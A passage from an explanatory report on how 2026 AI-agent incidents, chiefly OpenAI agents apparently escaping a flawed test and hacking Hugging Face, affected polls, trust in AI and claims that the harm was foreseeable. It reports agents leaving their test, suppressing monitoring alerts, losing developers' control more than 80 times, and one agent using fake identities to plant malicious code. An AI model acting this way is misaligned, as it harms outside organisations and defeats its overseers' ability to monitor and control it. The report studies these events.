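Two more YouGov polls found plenty of worry about AI in September. YouGov's British branch published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it called a series of warnings that week. In the United States, YouGov ran a poll for The Economist between 18 and 21 September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

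Neither result isolates the effect of the attack, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the other September warnings had also been in the news by then. Kasperson and colleagues list resignations "in conscience" among events with potentially high signal value, since the public may conclude from them that managers are hiding a risk. By their reasoning, Coxon's resignation could have increased people's fear even without an attack by an AI agent.

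More people may also have heard about the warnings than about the attack. The Straits Times reports that 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, while most people in the August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is loose because the focus groups were tiny and met a month earlier, and because many September stories about the warnings also mentioned the attack.

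Politicians were campaigning on the subject at the same time. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea, according to The Blaze. On 15 September, Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and candidates were arguing about data centres and jobs.

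The campaign could explain part of the gap between the parties. Trump favoured developing AI quickly, which gave his supporters a reason to play down its risks and his opponents a reason to stress them. The timing of Pew's results fits this explanation. In August 2024, 55 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the shares were 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. A year later, the share was 7 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

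However, the alliance between Sanders and Bannon shows that the sides did not divide neatly by party, and the September polls differ on how partisan the issue was. CBS News, which also used YouGov for its interviews, found in the same week that views of AI did not closely follow party. Fear of extinction may have been less partisan than the judgement that AI's risks are very serious, since someone might call the risks serious because of jobs, electricity bills or distrust of the president.

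YouGov's results by ideology resemble the first round of focus groups more than the second. Liberals had become more fearful and conservatives had not, as one would expect if executives' warnings were the main cause. If most Americans had heard about the attack and it had persuaded both groups, conservatives' concern should probably have risen too. But the early split in Pew's data suggests a third possibility, that liberals and conservatives were already diverging for political reasons and neither the warnings nor the attack made much difference.

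### A survey that could isolate the effect

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the news each person hears. Researchers have used news stories this way for decades. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news reports about public meetings on a local hazard. Readers rated the risk higher when the report described distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same.

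Researchers could randomly divide a representative sample into four groups. One would read an accurate account of the Hugging Face attack, another the executives' warnings, a third both, and the fourth an unrelated story of similar length. Everyone would then estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a stated year. Comparing the groups would show how much reading about the attack changes these estimates on its own and whether it makes the warnings more convincing.

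The account would need to include the errors in OpenAI's test and the weakened safeguards. If it described only an escape and a hack, the study would measure the effect of a persuasive but one-sided story. The researchers should also ask people beforehand whether they had heard of the attack, because those who had may already have changed their minds. They should question everyone again a few weeks later.

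Such a study would need far more people than a focus group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two halves of a sample on a yes-or-no question, researchers need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}570$$

people in each half, or about 3,140 altogether. In the four-group design, half the sample reads about the attack and half does not, so the same total is enough to measure its average effect. Testing whether that effect differs by 5 points between liberals and conservatives would take about four times as many people, or 12,500, even if the sample contained equal numbers of each.

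An experiment measures the effect of showing people a story that many of them would never have read otherwise. To measure the effect of the real news, researchers would also need to interview the same people before and after it. The best time for the second interview was between 21 July, when OpenAI announced its involvement, and 8 September, when Coxon resigned. In those seven weeks the public could learn about the attack but had not yet heard the September warnings.

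The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 members of a randomly recruited American panel a set of core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and asked a similar number the same questions in June and July. Interviews completed before 21 July could serve as the baseline for a follow-up in August. If people who had heard of the attack became more fearful between the baseline and the follow-up than people who had not, the news would be a likely cause. However, people who follow technology news also hear many other things about AI, which could explain the difference.

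## How news of harmful uses changes trust in AI

A person can lose trust in AI without expecting a catastrophe. Someone might, for example, refuse to ride in a self-driving taxi after reading about a crash. In experiments, people who read about one algorithm failing expect other algorithms to fail too, and this effect is usually stronger than the equivalent effect for human failures. There is less opinion data on real harms, and the results are more mixed. Fear of self-driving cars rose sharply after one death but didn't rise after a later, much-publicised injury.

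### Output, companies and government

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a chatbot's answers, in the company that made it, or in the government to keep that company in check. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may trust its answer but not the company.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 21 percent of Americans thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, 49 percent only some of the time and 27 percent hardly ever. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a broader group, businesses that use AI, including banks and shops that have never built a model.

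Pollsters ask whether the government does enough to oversee AI, but seldom whether people trust it to do so. In March, 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said it didn't do enough. People who say this may trust regulators and want more from them. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the United States, 43 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

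The same news can affect these kinds of trust differently. A reader of the Hugging Face story could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was careless and that its models were very capable, and so trust the company less without trusting its chatbot's answers any less.

### Why bad news may outweigh good

Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) drew on a survey in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community. Some items were meant to raise trust in the plant's managers and others to lower it. The students rated how strongly each item would affect their trust, and they rated the bad news as having a much greater effect than the good news.

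Slovic offered several explanations. An accident is a specific event with a date, while good management mostly means that nothing happens for a long time. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. And people who distrust a plant avoid the contact that might change their minds, so their distrust continues.

Asymmetry can also be perfectly rational. Suppose a careful operator has an accident on one day in 1,000 and a careless one on one day in 100. An accident multiplies the odds that the operator is careless by ten. A quiet day multiplies them by only 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, because careless operators have mostly quiet days too. The number of quiet days needed to cancel out one accident is

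$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(0.999/0.99)}\approx254$$

which is more than eight months. An observer who weighed the evidence correctly would lose trust in a day and regain it very slowly.

Slovic's survey has two weaknesses as evidence about real news. The students were predicting how their trust would change, and people may be poor judges of that. The good and bad items also weren't equal in size, and there is no obvious way to decide how good an inspection must be to match a given accident.

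People's prior opinions also affect how they react to news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry among 396 people in Britain who judged events involving genetically modified food. But people who already dislike a technology may give bad news more weight because it fits what they believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys on nuclear power and food in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. Since most Americans already distrust AI companies, good news about those companies may have less effect on trust, both because good news carries less weight than bad news and because it conflicts with what people already believe.

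### Whether people blame other AI systems

Trust spillover is a loss of trust in other AI systems or companies after one of them fails. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on something close to it, with 13 studies and 3,724 participants. Nearly all the studies were about government services in the United States. In a typical study, participants read a news article about an official decision that went badly wrong. One article described how Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of error in a different state, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

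The last column of the table shows the effect size *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual answers.

| Subject of the failure | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
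| Benefit fraud checks | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Police checks for child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

An effect of 0.35 is modest. In a randomly chosen pair of readers, one for each version, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the version made no difference. A second study with a sample matched to the population also found an effect of 0.35, so this is probably the best estimate for ordinary Americans.

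Longoni and colleagues think people generalise because they see algorithms as all alike. When the researchers told participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common, the rating for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm also gave another algorithm a lower rating if a person would make the final decision (4.30) than if the algorithm would decide alone (5.39). Knowing more about AI made no difference, either among technology workers or in a 16-question test.

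In every design in the table, all participants read about a failure. Without a group that read about none, we can't tell from the results how much the news lowered anyone's confidence. Participants may have expected more errors from algorithms all along. The effect of the note is evidence against this, since a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted after participants were told that algorithms differ.

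Longoni and colleagues measured trust directly only in the study on child abuse. People rated their trust in a second police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. The expectation that the second algorithm would fail accounted for only 0.36 of that 1.5-point gap. The rest may come from a dislike of police leaving such work to software, whether or not any software has failed. The proportions were similar when the researchers asked whether people would apply for benefits that an algorithm calculates.

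In another study in the series, Longoni and colleagues described the same error to 299 people as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). So a reader who blames the 2026 Hugging Face attack on AI should become more suspicious of Anthropic's models than one who blames it on OpenAI.

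### Judging all AIs by one

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, included a comparison group but measured moral judgement instead of trust. American participants read about an office assistant. In one version it deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and in the other it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally.

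| Group judged | After ordinary behaviour | After the malicious act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

The first study, with about 720 people, came closest to failing to replicate Longoni's result. One bad assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group, but the difference between chatbots and humans could have been due to chance. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged all AIs and all humans. This time, a bad assistant damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people know how varied humans are but don't have a similar picture of AI.

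"Double standard" refers to how much people's ratings changed, not to the ratings themselves. Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They had started with a better opinion of AIs than of humans, so their opinion of AIs had more room to fall.

### Newer experiments

Four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* again found that people generalise from AI errors more than from comparable human ones. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from an error. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) had already found in seven studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they think algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn makes them less reluctant. After an incident, a competitor can protect itself by explaining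 how its own system differs if people think all systems are alike, but if they think no system learns, the company that failed has to show what it changed.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied spillover between algorithms that do unrelated jobs. Bad results from one made people less willing to use the others, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

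In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 Americans worked with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order, and saw the correct answer after every round. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. People who see an AI's successes as well as its failures seem to react rather calmly to both.

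Two other experiments suggest that trust in AI sometimes survives a failure. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, people trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI didn't change detectably. This is weak evidence that the failure left trust in the AI intact, because with a sample of that size, split evenly, an effect size of 0.35 would go undetected about one time in four. The result does fit Longoni's finding about human oversight, since people seem to blame the person when one is in charge.

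The kind of failure may also matter. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on whether a robot would succeed, before and after watching a video of it. Slips (botched actions) lowered the robot's reliability score by 3.4 points and lapses (forgotten steps) by 2.5, while one of the mistakes (wrong plans) left it almost unchanged. The evidence for a difference between the failures was weak. If the difference is real, people may still think a machine is competent when it does the wrong thing well, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

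### An illustration: one failure in 100 uses

The following numbers are invented. Suppose Maria expects AI systems to fail in 2 percent of uses, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had watched 50 uses and seen one failure. She then learns that System A failed once in 100 uses. In the beta-binomial model, which Biswas and colleagues used as their standard of rational updating, she simply adds the new cases to the imagined old ones:

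$$\frac{1+1}{50+100}\approx1.3\%$$

Her opinion of System A has improved, because she had expected two failures. But a news report would probably mention the failure and leave out the 99 uses that went well. If Maria counts only what she reads, her estimate is

$$\frac{1+1}{50+1}\approx3.9\%$$

What she concludes about System B, made by another company, depends on how she thinks of AI.

| What Maria learns | System A | System B, if she treats systems as independent | System B, if she treats them as the same kind of thing |
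|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Only the failure | 3.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

When people treat AI systems as alike, both good and bad news about one system affects their view of the others. This damages System B's reputation only if the reporting is also one-sided. Most people probably fall between the two extremes. If Maria carried over about a third of the change, as Biswas's participants did between tasks, she would estimate System B's failure rate at roughly 2.6 percent.

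A failure in one AI system is sometimes, but not always, a reason to distrust others. Two chatbots built on the same model share its faults, while benefit algorithms from separate contractors may have nothing in common. The 2026 disclosures were evidence of a shared weakness, since three of the four companies had made the same kind of error in setting up their tests.

### Self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A few months earlier, 63 percent of American drivers had told the motoring association AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In April 2018, 73 percent said so. Polling on AI offers few closer before-and-after comparisons, and the change is too large to be sampling error. Herzberg's death may not account for all of it, because a driver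 using Tesla's Autopilot system died in a crash five days later.

Fear had been even higher in early 2017, at 78 percent, before a self-driving car had killed any pedestrian. It then fell, but the crash reversed part of that drop. The January after the crash, fear was still near its post-crash level, at 71 percent. The asymmetry principle predicts this slow recovery.

AAA's surveys showed no such effect after a later accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. AAA found 68 percent of drivers afraid of self-driving cars in January 2023 and 66 percent a year later, though the surveys are too far apart to rule out a brief jump in between.

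Over a longer period, opinion of how well driverless cars drive has improved. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and most of those who changed their minds now think it drives about as well. Driverless taxis spread to more American cities in those years, so many people could watch them complete ordinary journeys, and these uneventful uses were, unusually, as visible as the failures.

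### Sexual deepfakes

Misuse raises a different problem for trust, because the system does what its user asks. In early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

Quinnipiac polled Americans on AI in April 2025 and again in March 2026. Trust in AI-generated information was largely unchanged, which makes sense because fake nudes aren't evidence about whether a chatbot gets history right. The share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent. A rise would be expected if misuse mainly damages trust in the people who are supposed to prevent it, but this one is only about as large as the margin of error between two such polls. The Grok scandal was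 also one of many stories about AI in the 11 months between the polls.

In June and July 2026, 61 percent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would be bad for children's safety online over the next ten years, and 69 percent said it would be bad for privacy and data security. Pollsters have asked these more specific questions only once, so it isn't possible to tell how much of this concern came from deepfakes.

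The experiments on spillover don't fill this gap, because their participants read about algorithms that made errors or an AI that behaved maliciously, never about people who misused a working tool. After reading about misuse, some people may lose trust in AI companies that allow harmful requests, and others may blame only the users. The greater fear of misuse in the September polls doesn't show whom people hold responsible.

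### Whether late disclosure makes it worse

When a company reports a harm months afterwards, people can judge both the harm and the delay. The delay should mainly affect trust in the company, because it suggests that there may be other harms nobody has heard about. The reason for the delay matters a lot. Anthropic's initial failure to find one of its incidents suggests poor monitoring, while a company that knows about a harm and says nothing gives people a reason to doubt its future statements too.

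The Cruise accident shows how severe the consequences can be. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later and accused it of withholding the part of the video in which the taxi dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators. The state also cited the danger of the cars themselves, so even here the penalty for withholding information can't be separated from the penalty for harm. The suspension applied only to Cruise. Its main competitor, Waymo, kept its permits and went on expanding, and AAA's figures don't show that the public lost trust in driverless cars generally.

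No opinion data isolate the effect of delayed disclosure for the 2026 incidents. Google disclosed its models' break-ins in September, after a four-month delay, and Quinnipiac measured trust in AI leaders later that month, but respondents could also have been reacting to other September news. An experiment could easily separate these effects by describing the same break-in to everyone and varying only whether the company announced it within days or a journalist uncovered it months later.

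### Trust in 2026

The polls with a comparable earlier figure show small changes:

| Question | Target | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Output | Largely unchanged from April 2025 | 21% (March 2026) |
| Some or a lot of trust in leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Companies | None published | 24% (September 2026) |
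| Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | Companies | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Government | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |

Forty-five percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. There is no earlier reading to compare this with, so it can't show that the summer's news lowered trust. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses did fall after two years of gradual improvement, though it is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Young adults account for much of the decline. Among those under 30, trust in businesses fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust rose from 29 to 41 percent.

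The same 1,241 people answered both waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, so a change between waves can't simply come from reaching a different kind of person. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points, which shows that the panel could detect a change of opinion. But the second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and neither wave included a question about trust.

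### Using AI without trusting it

Americans used AI more even though their trust in it stayed low. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used it to research something they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 percent. Only 21 percent trusted AI's information most of the time, so at least 30 percent had used it for research without trusting it that much.

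They weren't necessarily being inconsistent. Suppose that a task takes 20 minutes by hand, that checking an AI's attempt takes 3, and that a failed attempt means doing the whole task by hand after all. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$, using it saves time on average whenever

$$3+(1-p)\times20<20$$

which is true for any $p$ above 15 percent. Somebody who thinks the AI is wrong more often than not would still do well to try it first. This works only where checking is quick and errors do little damage before anyone notices them.

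Where those conditions don't hold, people want a human involved. Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three percent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both the AI and a human. That matches the experiments in which human oversight removed the extra suspicion of algorithms.

People may also keep using a product from a company they distrust because the alternatives are no better or because an employer requires it. Users are also self-selected. In Annenberg's second wave, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it.

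AI use doesn't always grow, however. Between Annenberg's two waves, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce. The drop may be seasonal, because the second wave ran in early summer, when many students had no coursework. The break-ins can't have caused it, because the public didn't yet know about them.

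## How commentators present AI harms as foreseen, and how to test the claim

Between July and November 2026, several writers described the Hugging Face attack as something people should have seen coming. The people they credited with foresight included AI experts, the tellers of folk tales and OpenAI's own staff. Researchers had warned in print before July that AI agents could cause harm nobody asked for, which supports a broad version of the claim. There is much less evidence that people outside OpenAI foresaw an attack like this one. Claims of foresight are hard to trust without a written record, because people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

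### What the commentators claimed

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the American magazine The Nation on 14 September, David Futrelle compares OpenAI's first disclosure to seeing a single cockroach, which usually means there are many more. The word "deniers" implies that experts gave good warnings and other people refused to listen. But Ajeya Cotra, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose warnings Futrelle quotes, were all writing after the attack, and mostly about what might come next. Cotra thought the incident felt like more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction over the next decade. Neither statement shows that anyone had predicted that AI agents would attack a company. The attack does refute the view that AI agents would never break out of a test, but someone could accept every detail of OpenAI's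 reports and still think AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity.

In the Sunday Times' *The AI Pandora's Box is open*, a South African columnist finds warnings in much older stories. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an apprentice uses magic to make mops and buckets do his chores, then can't stop the flood that follows. Genies grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended. The columnist also mentions the paper-clip story, in which an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole world into them, including people. The columnist thinks that after so many warnings, it would be "disingenuous" to write that nobody saw the AI swarms coming.

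These stories resemble the attack in one respect, since OpenAI's agents pursued success on a test far beyond what the company wanted. But they would fit almost any technology that had unwanted effects. The columnist takes the folk tales as a warning that outcomes are unpredictable, and such a warning will seem to come true whatever goes wrong.

A column from early August in the Indian newspaper DT Next describes its writer's meeting in May with Nate Soares, who argued that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival. The writer did not cover the subject then because it seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst, and took it up only after the break-ins. The writer claims no foresight, and this account is more credible than most memories of what people used to think, because hindsight bias would lead someone to remember having taken the danger seriously all along. The column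 credits Soares with an early warning, but he was warning about superintelligence, which OpenAI's agents did not have.

Paul Richman's reader essay for the Long Island newspaper Newsday, *Are we asleep at the AI wheel?* (Richman, 2026), is closer to the general alarm that pollsters record. Richman, who once helped develop microchips, wrote in late November that AI was starting to go rogue and that its developers were losing control. He found it "no wonder" that industry experts warn AI could wipe out humanity within ten years. He treats the attack as a reason to believe the warnings, not as something they had predicted. When he writes that he has seen this before, he means how fast technology can develop.

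In *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’* (McGee, 2026), a 27 July column for The Free Press, Patrick McGee wrote that the world was getting uncomfortably close to an AI agent that eliminates a person who is in the way of its task. He wrote this before any such death, so if one happens, his prediction will not be hindsight. But "uncomfortably close" could mean one year or twenty, so it is hard to say when the prediction would have failed.

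Glyn Moody objects to the way many of these writers describe the incidents. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), he says the word "rogue" unhelpfully gives human qualities to machines. He thinks it makes good headlines but obscures important issues. He doesn't think the incidents were harmless, though, and describes another case, at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented several fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project.

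His objection matters for claims of foresight because "AI goes rogue" is the plot of many films, so anyone who describes the attack that way will find an old story that matches it. A fuller description would include weakened safeguards, test tasks that were impossible to solve, and agents that misunderstood how an automated grader worked, none of which appears in *The Terminator*.

### Foreseeability in California's suit against OpenAI

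California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also rejects the science-fiction version, but his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

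In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it. California claims that OpenAI could have anticipated, from the information it had before 11 July, that its models would get out and harm someone else. That claim doesn't depend on whether the public expected the attack or whether a film had shown something similar.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment, and notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

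Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A general warning about AI-powered cyberattacks covers criminals who use AI as well as agents that act alone. The 80 cases make the attack more foreseeable only if OpenAI knew about them beforehand. Any it found later by searching its records show that it hadn't been looking closely enough. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

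Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's autumn disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings are relevant to the danger of future attacks, but they came after July and so can't show what OpenAI should have expected then. The best evidence of that is what its staff saw in the weeks before, including the message-board activity in late May that led an internal team to forbid internet access.

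OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is an awkward defence against the charge that the harm was foreseeable, because a problem every lab knows about should be easier to anticipate. The defence is stronger if the other labs identified the problem only after July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted them to check their own records.

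In July, Hugging Face wrote that the attack fitted a scenario the industry had been forecasting. On 2 August its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that it felt "very weird and unprecedented". A lawyer could quote the company to argue either that the attack was foreseen or that it wasn't, but both descriptions can be true, since people can forecast something that has never happened before.

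The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on either claim.

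Neither claim is for negligence, the area of law where foreseeability is best known, so the court may never have to decide whether the attack was foreseeable in the sense negligence law requires. Anyone who later sues an AI developer for negligence will face that question, and Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* why the answer is uncertain.

A person who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Foreseeability can come up at each of these stages, and much depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. A plaintiff might make the harm sound foreseeable by saying that an AI agent left its test and damaged another company. The defendant might make the same event sound like a freak accident by saying that 700 agents, stuck on impossible tasks, organised themselves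 on a message board and attacked a company to learn about a grader.

Abungu wants courts to ask whether the general category of harm was foreseeable. He argues that developers choose to build systems that are hard to interpret, so they shouldn't be able to avoid liability by pointing to those systems' unpredictability. He limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Two other legal scholars he discusses, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, also think liability should depend on the general risk and not the exact mechanism. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom he also cites, say it isn't clear how courts will decide such cases.

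*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) raises the further difficulty that ordinary people can't be expected to foresee what will go wrong, because AI systems often behave unlike humans in unexpected ways. How much anyone can foresee depends largely on how carefully developers investigate their own systems, and they currently have little incentive to do so. If a court considered only what a company had known, the company could protect itself by not investigating. Anthropic, for example, learned that its models had broken into real organisations only because it audited its old test runs.

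### The three parts of hindsight bias

A court that judges OpenAI will know about the attack, and so does every commentator. The psychologists Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, review research on how such knowledge changes people's judgement. They divide the bias into three parts:

- Altered memory is the belief that "I said it would happen". Someone who told a pollster in 2025 that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do might now remember having disagreed.
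- Inevitability is the belief that "it had to happen". A reader who learns about the weakened safeguards and the impossible tasks might conclude that an attack was bound to follow, although many tests with similar flaws may have ended without one.
- Foreseeability is the belief that "I knew it would happen". A person can feel this without having made any prediction.

Foreseeability in this psychological sense is a person's feeling about their own knowledge. A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated, and a judge or juror who has the feeling may mistake it for evidence about the defendant.

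Researchers measure each part differently. They need a written record of a person's earlier prediction to detect altered memory. They measure inevitability by asking people whether they agree with a statement such as "no different outcome was possible", and foreseeability by asking them to rate how easily they could have predicted the event. Roese and Vohs think the three parts build on one another, with altered memory at the bottom, but they say there is little evidence for this so far.

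The bias has several causes. People connect the outcome with what they already know, which strengthens the memories that fit it but not the others. They also look for a story to explain the outcome, and a better story produces a stronger bias. A surprising outcome can seem especially predictable, but only once people have found an explanation for it. If this applies to the Hugging Face attack, METR's detailed report may have made the attack look more predictable than the first confusing announcements did. People also like to think the world is orderly, and they find it flattering to say they saw something coming.

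After July, it is sensible for anyone designing a test to assume that agents may cooperate with one another. This is learning from an event, not bias. It is a mistake, however, to assume that designers already knew this in June.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students short accounts of little-known events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students got no further information. The others read one more sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it really had. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

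| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without a result | Average estimate after reading that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events. Knowing the supposed outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its estimated odds. The odds rose most for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

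Knowing the outcome also affected which facts students considered important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. People can come to see a detail as a warning sign simply because they know what came after it.

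Hindsight may also have made the message-board activity that OpenAI's staff saw in May seem more important. But it can't explain all of that importance, since the staff took the activity seriously enough at the time to forbid internet access.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates for it were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. So people who try to ignore an outcome mostly fail, and they also overestimate how much others could have known. A commentator who writes that "everyone saw it coming" may be making both mistakes.

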